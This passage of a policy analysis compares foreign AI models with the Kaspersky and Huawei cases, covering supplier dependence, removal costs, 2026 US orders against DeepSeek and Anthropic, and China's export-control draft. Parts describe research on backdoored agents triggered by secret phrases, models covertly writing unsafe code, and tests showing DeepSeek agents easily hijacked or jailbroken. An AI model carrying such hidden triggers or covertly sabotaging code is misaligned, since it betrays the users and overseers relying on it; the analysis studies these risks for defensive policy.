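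Researchers have shown parts of this in experiments, though nobody has published evidence of such a phrase in a released Chinese model. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, a backdoor can stay inactive until the model receives a certain prompt or reaches a certain stage of using its tools. It can then affect the commands the model runs, what the model stores in memory and whether it leaks data. The experiments in *Malice in Agentland* (2025) produced backdoored agents that did better on ordinary tasks than models without the additional training, so a buyer choosing among them by performance would have been inclined to pick a compromised one.

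Defenders of open weights can answer that users decide which tools a model gets and can restrict them. A company can limit its agent to contacting a short list of addresses, log every request, and require a person to approve anything unusual. These measures also protect against a much more common attack that needs no backdoor, in which a stranger plants instructions on a web page. An attacker who triggers a backdoor with a secret phrase risks leaving the phrase in the logs. Once an investigator finds it, anyone can test it on their own copy of the model.

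But a restricted agent is less useful, and some jobs require it to read text from strangers. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the American companies in the House report use Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. A customer assistance model reads mostly outsiders' text, which an inventory model may never see. A secret phrase could also work on a model that had resisted every ordinary planted instruction in testing, so passing those tests would not rule out this attack. For agents that read outsiders' text, limiting what they can access is probably better protection than checking the model file.

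### Behaviour fixed before release

A model could do some kinds of harm without a network connection. For example, it could write slightly unsafe code for certain kinds of project. If people install that code on an internet-facing server, anyone who knows what to look for can break in. In this respect the weights resemble Thompson's compiler, which also needed nothing further from its author.

The developer would still have to act without seeing the results. The SolarWinds hackers tested their method first, saw which customers had installed the backdoor, and concentrated on about a hundred of them. In Bloomberg's account of the Australian attack, the malicious code erased itself within days. A developer that has published weights can do none of this. It would also have to find out which programs its model had written. Planting such a behaviour therefore makes more sense for a state that wants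 many weak systems and is willing to wait than for one that needs to enter a particular ministry by a particular date. The user can also have people and other tools check the code, as many companies do with code from their own staff.

### Defects that the maker never repairs

The lack of a connection also prevents a well-meaning developer from repairing downloaded copies. If researchers find a prompt that makes a hosted model reveal confidential data, its developer can change the service for everyone the same day. The same prompt will keep working on every unchanged copy of a downloaded model, including those whose owners never hear of the problem. Pango's argument for replacing Kaspersky without asking users also applies here, since people who have to get a fix themselves often don't.

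An unchanged model goes out of date more slowly than an antivirus program without updates. A model that sorted invoices correctly last year will do so this year. But its known weaknesses accumulate, and attackers can study the file for as long as they like. Owners can work around these weaknesses, and outsiders can publish repaired versions without the developer's permission, which nobody could do for Kaspersky's software. This work takes people who understand models and follow the research. A large bank can employ them, but a small clinic that installed a model and forgot about it may be safer with a hosted service, if it has good reason to trust the host.

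## Dependence on a supplier and the cost of removing it

A supplier can harm a customer without tampering with its product, by stopping deliveries. The supplier's government can force it to stop, and so can a third country whose parts it needs. Inspecting the product cannot rule this out. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to ZTE, which had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE relied on American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. Commerce lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay another billion dollars.

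Dependence also makes it expensive to act on a suspicion of sabotage. A government can order a product's removal at any time, but the cost grows as customers buy more of the product and build more around it.

### Britain's seven-year removal

Britain reversed its policy on Huawei in less than six months, after American sanctions led the company to redesign its products. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department required chip factories anywhere in the world to get a licence before using American equipment to make chips that Huawei had designed. British officials then lost confidence in the redesigned products. Neither Huawei nor Beijing had cut off supplies. The sanctions gave ministers a technical reason to change their minds, but they were probably not the whole explanation, because many members of the governing party had wanted Huawei out for other reasons.

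On July 14, 2020, Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that phone companies could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had to remove what they already had by the end of 2027. He estimated that this decision and the January limits would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

Early 5G equipment worked with the 4G equipment on the same mast, and in practice the two had to come from the same maker. A phone company replacing Huawei's 5G radios therefore often had to replace its 4G radios too, although the order did not cover them.

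A shorter deadline also raises the cost of removal. Suppose equipment lasts ten years and a phone company replaces a tenth of it each year. The company has to scrap about 30% of the equipment early if it has seven years to remove a supplier, and about 70% if it has three. Dowden argued that a shorter timetable would also raise the risk of disrupting mobile service. Philip Jansen, then BT's chief executive, said he would ideally want seven years for 5G and could perhaps manage it in five. A longer deadline lowers the cost but keeps the distrusted equipment running for longer. German phone companies, which have until the end of 2029 to replace Huawei's management software, made a similar trade.

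In October 2022 the UK government extended an already long timetable, giving phone companies eleven more months, until the end of 2023, to remove Huawei from their core networks, and BT still missed the new deadline.

### The American bill for rural networks

The largest American phone companies had mostly avoided Huawei, partly because officials had been warning them since around 2010, but small rural companies had bought its equipment because it was cheap. In March 2020 Congress ordered the FCC to pay these small companies to remove and replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, a programme usually called "rip and replace".

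The FCC's first survey, in 2020, put the cost of removal at about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion. The companies then applied for $5.6 billion, of which the FCC accepted $4.98 billion as reasonable. It approved 126 applications but could pay only about 39.5% of the accepted costs. By 2024, 40% of the recipients had told the FCC that they could not finish without more money. Some had to choose between running old equipment that had become hard to maintain and shutting down parts of their networks.

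Congress closed the funding gap in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid from a sale of radio frequencies. The FCC raised the recipients' allocations to the full amount in 2025. The original law had given each company one year from its first payment to finish the work, but the FCC had to grant many extensions. Most recipients had still not finished by December 2024, more than four years after the law passed.

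The early warnings saved the large companies most of this expense, which is the best argument for acting before customers have bought much. But an early ban also has drawbacks. Australia excluded Huawei in August 2018, before it had auctioned its main 5G frequencies. In January 2019 TPG, which was building a new mobile network with Huawei equipment, abandoned the project after spending about 100 million Australian dollars, and customers lost a prospective fourth national network. A government that bans early also has less evidence, and may exclude a supplier that would never have done harm.

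### Why Kaspersky was quicker to remove

Kaspersky's American business ended far sooner. Commerce announced the ban on June 20, 2024, and the last permitted update came little more than three months later. Kaspersky had fewer than 50 employees in the United States. One of its last updates moved nearly a million computers to a competing product, with no equipment to remove. Federal agencies had also found it fairly easy to remove the software earlier. A Homeland Security official told Congress in November 2017 that only about 15% of them had found any trace of it.

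Antivirus programs are easy to replace because they do much the same job in much the same place, and customers rarely build anything on top of them. Replacement was harder for companies that had put Kaspersky's engine into their own products, because they had to find a new engine, adapt their software to it and test the result.

### How hard it is to replace a model

Some uses of AI models are as easy to switch as antivirus software. Many model providers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced for its own service, and so does vLLM, which many people use to run downloaded weights. A programmer can then switch by changing the web address, the access key and the name of the model. The work that remains depends on what the customer has built:

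| What the customer has built | What has to change with a new model |
|---|---|
| A chat window or a simple summarising tool | An address, a key and a name |
| A set of carefully tuned prompts | The prompts, after testing each one again |
| A searchable archive that a model has indexed | The whole index, because two models' numbers are not comparable |
| A model trained further on the customer's data | The further training, from the beginning |
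| A product from another company with an unnamed model inside | Unknown until the other company reveals the model |

Tuned prompts are hard to move to another model because models respond differently to the same wording. A prompt that makes one model return a tidy list may make another add a paragraph of explanation, which breaks the program that reads the list. Suppose a company has 50 prompts and checks each one on 200 examples. Reviewing the 10,000 new answers at one minute each would take one employee about a month. Automatic checks can do much of this work if the company has already written them.

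Further training ties the customer more closely to one supplier. A LoRA adapter contains adjustments to particular weights, so it is useless with any other base model. The customer can train a new adapter on the same examples if it still has them, but must collect them again if a contractor trained the model and kept them. The National Law Review reports that Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the base of roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face. It also reports that South Korea dropped Naver, one of its largest technology companies, from a national AI programme for relying on components that were not independently trained. Countries that want their own model may therefore pay to replace a foreign base before they depend on it, as Australia did with 5G.

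Unlabelled use is the worst case, because nobody can replace a model they don't know is there. The rural American companies, by contrast, could count their Huawei equipment.

Replacing Huawei equipment was mostly a one-time cost, whereas a company that gives up a cheap Chinese model may pay more for every request from then on. At the widest price gap that House investigators found, a company that spends $10,000 a month would have to spend $300,000. Most companies would pay far less than that if a weaker American open-weight model were good enough for them. Nearly 200 American startups asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to a Chinese statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The statement was part of Beijing's case against American sanctions, but startups have an obvious reason to want to keep using cheap models.

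### The June letter to Anthropic

A government can quickly stop the supply of a hosted model, as the US Commerce Department did on June 12, 2026. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Willison (2026), a programmer who was testing Fable 5 with a message every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

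The government had apparently learned of a way around the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed involved only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government published neither its evidence nor the letter, though a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

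Commerce relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the second lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an export might reach foreign military intelligence. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used the first power before.

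The legal weakness was that foreigners used the models remotely and received no copy of them. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export. Mayer Brown also points to a pending bill that would give the department authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that authority. The government's case is stronger on the danger, since the models could reportedly find unknown vulnerabilities and write programs to exploit them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter struck down.

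The department lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. On June 30 it dropped the licence requirement for both models in return for security commitments from Anthropic, as reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on July 1, but in practice Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to The National Law Review.

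The practical damage was small because the models were only days old, so few customers could have built much on them, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Willison got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, and 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic's own apps moved users to that model or to their chosen default. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have forced customers to find another supplier the same evening. Foreign governments noticed the order, and President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", and that this would also hurt American AI companies.

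American customers who buy from a domestic company avoid the risk of a foreign government's order, but their own government can still issue one. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a court blocked parts of the government's action a month later.

### China's October draft

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own controls, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that Beijing has lately used the catalogue for rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where the rest of the world depends on Chinese producers.

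The draft would require a licence to export a large model's weights, its unpublished source code and other core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

As of October 20, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold. The largest had used about a fifth of the computation required. Four recent Chinese models passed the second, including Kimi K3. The third is vague because the ministries named no ranking body and rankings often disagree. More models will probably qualify soon. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

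The exceptions matter most to users abroad. Under the draft, AI technology that is already public, for instance through open-source release, falls outside the controls, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's analysis. A developer that wants to publish the weights of a new restricted model could get an automatic licence. Foreigners could also go on using restricted models that companies host. Washington had treated remote use as an export, whereas Beijing's draft concerns the transfer of the technology itself:

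| Use by foreigners | The June letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | China's draft, for a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the model over the internet | Needed a licence | No licence |
| Running it on a foreign customer's computers | Anthropic did not offer this | Licence |
| Downloading newly published weights | Anthropic did not offer this | Licence for the developer, supposedly automatic |
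| Using weights published earlier | None existed | No licence |

Beijing's draft therefore puts conditions on releasing model weights, which gives a Chinese supplier the least power over its users, and leaves alone hosted access, which gives it the most. Chinese officials have a simpler explanation, that releasing weights gives away a company's technology while hosting the model does not.

The ministry says it will approve exports under the automatic licence almost as soon as a company reports them (Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026)). But a developer that can now publish when it likes would have to ask first, and officials could tighten the procedure without banning anything. The licence covers only restricted technologies, and the draft would prohibit the export of models that are trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law, and then offered as a service.

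One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on October 16, and requires exporters to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives the licensing of model weights to foreign users as an example and warns companies not to treat the proposed exceptions as already in force. ChinaTalk noted that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

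*The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant, told The Straits Times that it was more than routine and that Beijing was showing it would not stand still while relations with the West improved. Both may be right, since a routine list can still be useful in a dispute. The consultation closed on November 15, and on December 3 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

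### Copies in hand and versions to come

A customer who has already downloaded a model's weights can keep using them after a cut-off, because they run without the developer's involvement. Storing a copy is cheap, since even Kimi K3, at more than five terabytes, fits on one large hard disk.

Such a copy protects the customer only if the customer can run it. A company that rents Kimi K3 from an American cloud provider depends on that provider, which may need an agreement with Moonshot that the American or Chinese government could end. Running the largest models domestically requires expensive chips, mostly from Nvidia, so a ministry that stops depending on a Chinese or American model may still depend on American hardware.

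The customer has no such protection for the next version. Beijing could refuse a licence, and Washington can slow Chinese developers by limiting their access to chips, much as its sanctions disrupted Huawei's products. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres limits that access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the same rule finally rescinded the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

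ChinaTalk suggests that the Chinese draft gives developers a reason to publish new models before the controls become final, since anything already public would be exempt. Users may therefore see more releases at first and fewer later. A customer cut off from new releases would still have a working model, and could move to another supplier when that model fell too far behind.

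## The 2026 American orders against DeepSeek compared with the Kaspersky ban

A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer stops publishing, but a government can still order its own offices to delete it. On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security told American civilian agencies to remove everything made by DeepSeek. The order covers the app and website, which send data to China, as well as the free models and other companies' products developed with those models. It is the clearest American example of officials applying the reasoning used against Kaspersky to model weights.

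### The 2018 act and its first use

Homeland Security's 2017 directive against Kaspersky could not cover military or intelligence systems, and agencies had no regular way to share what they knew about a supplier. Congress tried to solve both problems with the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The act created a council, chaired by an official from the White House budget office, with members from Homeland Security, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several other departments.

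A supplier that the council wants to exclude has 30 days to respond, according to Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?*. The act keeps this exchange confidential until an official issues an order. The supplier can then ask the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled against Kaspersky in 2018, to review the order. Officials can act against almost any information technology, including cloud services and devices in which the computing is incidental (Mayer Brown, 2026).

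Contractors must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months, as Mayer Brown (2026) explains in its analysis of a dispute with Anthropic. If an order could affect them, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into what they supply and use. The contract clause does not require an audit, so a contractor mainly has to review the information it already has.

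Agencies had to put these clauses into new contracts from December 2023, nearly two years before the first order, which was against the Swiss company Acronis. The order excluded Acronis from intelligence agency purchases and required the removal of its products from systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. It took effect on July 11, 2025, two months before its publication, and has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

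The published order gave no reason, as The National Law Review pointed out. The company's founder was born in Soviet Leningrad, but it is unclear whether that influenced the decision. The first use of the act therefore revealed little about how much evidence the council requires, though it showed that a company from a friendly country can be a target.

### The Homeland Security order

Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 carries the signature of Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security. It binds civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department, but not their national security systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), which quotes the official notice at length, describes two duties:

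- Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including lists of approved products and online marketplaces.
- They must remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

The order mentions other companies' products only where it requires removal. Read literally, it lets an agency buy an American tool built on DeepSeek but then requires the agency to remove it from its computers at once. Homeland Security is very unlikely to have meant that, and Reuters reported that the order also bans such purchases (*US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, The Straits Times).

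An agency can ask for an exemption or more time. It has to explain why, for instance because removal would stop it from doing essential work, and how it would otherwise reduce the risk. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, decides. Requests were due within 60 days of the order's issuance. Counted from July 24, the deadline was September 22, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. Agencies knew about the order in July, but a contractor that learned of it in October was too late to ask its agency to apply. Contractors that find DeepSeek in their work for civilian agencies have three business days to report it, according to The Legal 500.

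The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders for their own systems. Crowell & Moring note that the civilian order reaches further because it includes products developed using DeepSeek implementations. Congress had already restricted DeepSeek on intelligence systems in December 2025. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, summarises the provision as barring "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service" from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security work. That wording covers the app much more clearly than it covers the model's weights.

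### Reasons about the app and reasons about the weights

Homeland Security's reasons mostly concern the hosted service, which uses Chinese servers, collects account data and could send officials' prompts to China. The department added that DeepSeek may be able to track users' devices. The drafters evidently knew that not every use involves the hosted service, because the passage on accounts begins "For DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models", as quoted in ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*.

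One sentence of the order is about the models and says they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The next sentence supports this with research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Flaws in the app are not evidence of flaws in the weights, and an agency that runs DeepSeek's R1 on its own server doesn't need the app. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* adds that the department warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful answers, which would be a reason to avoid the weights too. Other accounts that quote the order at length do not include this warning, so I would not rely much on it.

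Some of the reasons would also apply to other companies. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* noted that nearly every major model takes prompts, and that DeepSeek was the only Chinese developer named. Alibaba's models are downloaded far more often than DeepSeek's. Homeland Security could answer that the council has to start with some company, and that DeepSeek has the best-known app.

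A simple rule is also more convenient, because an agency's security staff can look for a company's name more easily than they can check whether each copy of a model is really offline, and the government has plenty of other models to choose from. Convenience is a fair reason for a customer to prefer such a rule, but the order presents its scope as a response to specific threats.

### What American testers found

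The government had better evidence about the weights than it used in the order. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. It found that DeepSeek's agents were far easier to hijack with planted instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, one R1 version obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government about four times as often as the American ones.

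A downloaded copy keeps these weaknesses, but how much each one matters depends on how an agency uses the model. Hijacking is a serious problem for an AI agent that reads outsiders' documents. Weak resistance to jailbreaks mainly helps people who want to misuse the model, for example to write malware, which is a small risk among a tax office's own clerks. Slanted answers on Taiwan would matter to the State Department but hardly at all to an office that sorts invoices.

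According to HS Today's *Deepseek Exposed*, the House select committee on China concluded in an April 2025 report that the DeepSeek app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, and that the model manipulates answers to suit the Communist Party. The committee also thought DeepSeek had very likely copied American models through distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA made a similar accusation about copying against DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The Homeland Security order does not cite that accusation, which has little bearing on whether the models are safe to run.

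None of these findings includes malware in DeepSeek's weights or a backdoor with a trigger, though tests of this kind would probably miss one.

### The two procedures side by side

The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's sales to the public in 2024, while the DeepSeek orders cover only what the government buys and uses. In that respect they are closer to the 2017 Kaspersky directive.

| | Kaspersky determination, 2024 | DeepSeek orders, 2026 |
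|---|---|---|
| People covered | Kaspersky, its resellers and, indirectly, every American customer | Federal agencies and contractors working for them |
| Published evidence | Three reasoned findings, plus a confidential appendix | A short summary of risks in the civilian order; no reasons in the other two |
| Supplier's chance to reply | Meetings and written replies, which the determination discusses | 30 days under the act; no public reply from DeepSeek |
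| Safeguards | Commerce considered the company's proposals and rejected them | Agencies can propose their own when they ask for an exception |
| Time to comply | About three months before updates had to stop | Immediate removal, unless an agency gets an exception |
| Review | Possible in court, but Kaspersky did not sue | Appeals court in Washington; yearly review by the Secretary |

A government can more easily defend thinner reasoning when it is choosing its own tools. In 2018 the judges compared the ban on federal use of Kaspersky to a customer taking its business elsewhere, and a customer doesn't have to give a rejected supplier a long explanation.

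The orders affect more than the government's own tools. A software company with one civilian federal contract has to keep DeepSeek out of that work, and may find it simpler to stop using it altogether. Banks and insurers may also treat a federal order as advice. If the orders influence companies they don't bind, the lack of published evidence about the weights is a more serious fault.

The administration also held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List to avoid raising tensions with China, according to the Tom's Hardware article *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*.

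### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

This phrase has no settled meaning in software. An implementation is usually a working version of a design, so the phrase could mean copies of DeepSeek's models, services that run them, or both. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the wording raises "significant questions about software provenance". Its scope depends on what an agency or contractor has.

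The order almost certainly covers a copy of R1 that an agency has downloaded and runs on its own server, because DeepSeek made the model and Crowell & Moring report that the order names the company's free open-source models as a source of threats. On the plain wording, even the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to a civilian department, would need an exception to keep a copy for testing. The published reasons for the order barely apply to a local copy, though, because it needs no account and sends nothing to China, and an agency could make this point when asking for an exception.

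The phrase seems to fit fine-tuned descendants best, meaning models made by training DeepSeek's weights further. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published one called R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions censored in China. Most of the model's knowledge still comes from DeepSeek's training, and a hidden function might too, since further training removes some backdoors and leaves others. A similar question arises about products built on the services of American companies that offer DeepSeek's models to customers, such as Snowflake and Vercel, which are named in Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems*.

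The order sets no limit on how many adaptations can separate a covered model from DeepSeek's original. A vendor may have bought a model from a startup that built it on another company's adaptation of DeepSeek. The vendor may not know this, even if the startup does. Because the vendor's inquiry covers only information it already has, it could honestly report that it found nothing.

Distillation is the hardest case. Nvidia's published training data for some Nemotron models include answers written by R1. In ordinary English, those models were "developed using" DeepSeek, but they contain none of its weights, and the experiments on distilled backdoors found that written answers pass on a hidden trigger poorly. If the order did cover every model trained on some DeepSeek text, agencies might have to remove American models whose developers had disclosed their use of it, while models whose developers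 had not could stay in use.

Testing could help a little. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* suggests looking for the linguistic traces that one model's answers leave in another. But people have posted DeepSeek's answers all over the web, so a model can pick up those traces even if nobody meant to copy DeepSeek.

ITPro goes further in its own summary, describing the ban as covering any technology built with help from DeepSeek's models. On that reading, an accounting program would fall under the order if a programmer had once asked DeepSeek to write forty lines of it. The finished program would contain no model, and a reviewer could read those forty lines.

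Commerce's Kaspersky ban was clearer. It covered products that contained Kaspersky's software under another name, and a vendor could usually find out whether a product included the engine. The DeepSeek phrase depends on how a product was made, which an inspector often cannot tell from the product itself. Commerce also exempted Kaspersky's purely informational reports, and a collection of DeepSeek's written answers looks more like one of those reports than like an antivirus engine, even if it can influence a model trained on it.

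The order is probably best read as covering products that contain DeepSeek's weights, including altered ones, or that send requests to a DeepSeek model. This reading would match the Kaspersky rule fairly closely and give contractors a test they can apply. It would exclude distilled models and code that DeepSeek helped write. Homeland Security could settle the matter with a page of guidance.

### Device bans at home and abroad

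Texas was the first American state to ban DeepSeek from official devices, in January 2025, and at least 17 states had some form of ban by that November, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*. The Navy and NASA also told their staff not to use it. Most of these bans were written with the app in mind. The Commerce Department told employees not to download, view or open any app or website tied to DeepSeek (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*), but it is unclear whether this covers a DeepSeek model running on the department's own server.

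Virginia's February 2025 order cited concerns about both DeepSeek's service and its model. It mentioned the service's unencrypted transmission and the Chinese government's possible access to user data, as well as the model's weakness against jailbreaks and its failure to block harmful prompts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*.

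Australia treated the two companies almost identically. On February 4, 2025, its Department of Home Affairs directed government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices. Seventeen days later it issued a similar direction against Kaspersky, with a deadline of April 1. Both directions applied only to the government's own systems. Both cited an unacceptable risk to the government, but neither included the threat analysis behind it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the DeepSeek decision was based on risk rather than the company's country of origin.

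Comparing DeepSeek with Kaspersky makes sense for an official in charge of government laptops, since both a chatbot app and an antivirus program send data to a foreign company. The comparison is of little use for judging self-hosted weights, which the Australian direction did not discuss separately.

### China's response

China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and called on Washington to revoke "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). It said the order disregarded what Trump and Xi had agreed, and urged Washington to use the two countries' new AI dialogue. It threatened "all necessary measures" without naming any. On the day the order became public, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over alleged theft of AI trade secrets, and the ministry objected to that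 too.

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology. This complaint is stronger against the order's treatment of downloadable models than against its treatment of the app. Beijing would also find it awkward to argue that governments should not worry about where officials' prompts go, because it restricts foreign technology in its own offices for similar reasons.

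### An American supplier as a supply-chain risk

In 2026 the Pentagon used the same kind of power against Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic did not want the military to use its models for weapons that fire without human involvement or for mass surveillance. Defense Daily's *Pentagon CTO Confirms Work With Anthropic Is ‘Under Review’* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had no intention of doing either. The department still would not accept the company's restrictions.

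On February 27 President Trump told agencies on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. But the formal letter applied only to the department's own procurements, Mayer Brown reported. The law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the government had not issued a FASCSA exclusion order against the company.

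The Pentagon relied on two laws that let it act without the council. One is a military procurement law that, according to Mondaq, does not require the department to notify the company or hear its reply. The other, part of the 2018 act, lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases. Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the president's directive and the designation under the military law, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

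The government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during a military operation. Commerce made the same argument about access against Kaspersky, though that case also involved a foreign state. Anthropic answered that it could not reach models running on the military's classified networks. If that is right, the company had about as much control over those copies as DeepSeek has over a downloaded copy of R1.

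Supporters of the designation can say that an army should not depend on a supplier that may object to its orders. The Pentagon could have avoided that dependence by ending the contract, as any customer can. Designating the company a security risk also affected the contractors that used its models in their military work.

The wording of the laws gives American suppliers limited protection. The military law defines supply-chain risk as something "an adversary" might do, which helped Anthropic. But the 2018 act covers "any person", so it can reach an American supplier as well as a Chinese one. In June 2026 the president also issued a memorandum for the military and intelligence agencies, directing agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, according to Mondaq. That test applies regardless of a company's nationality.
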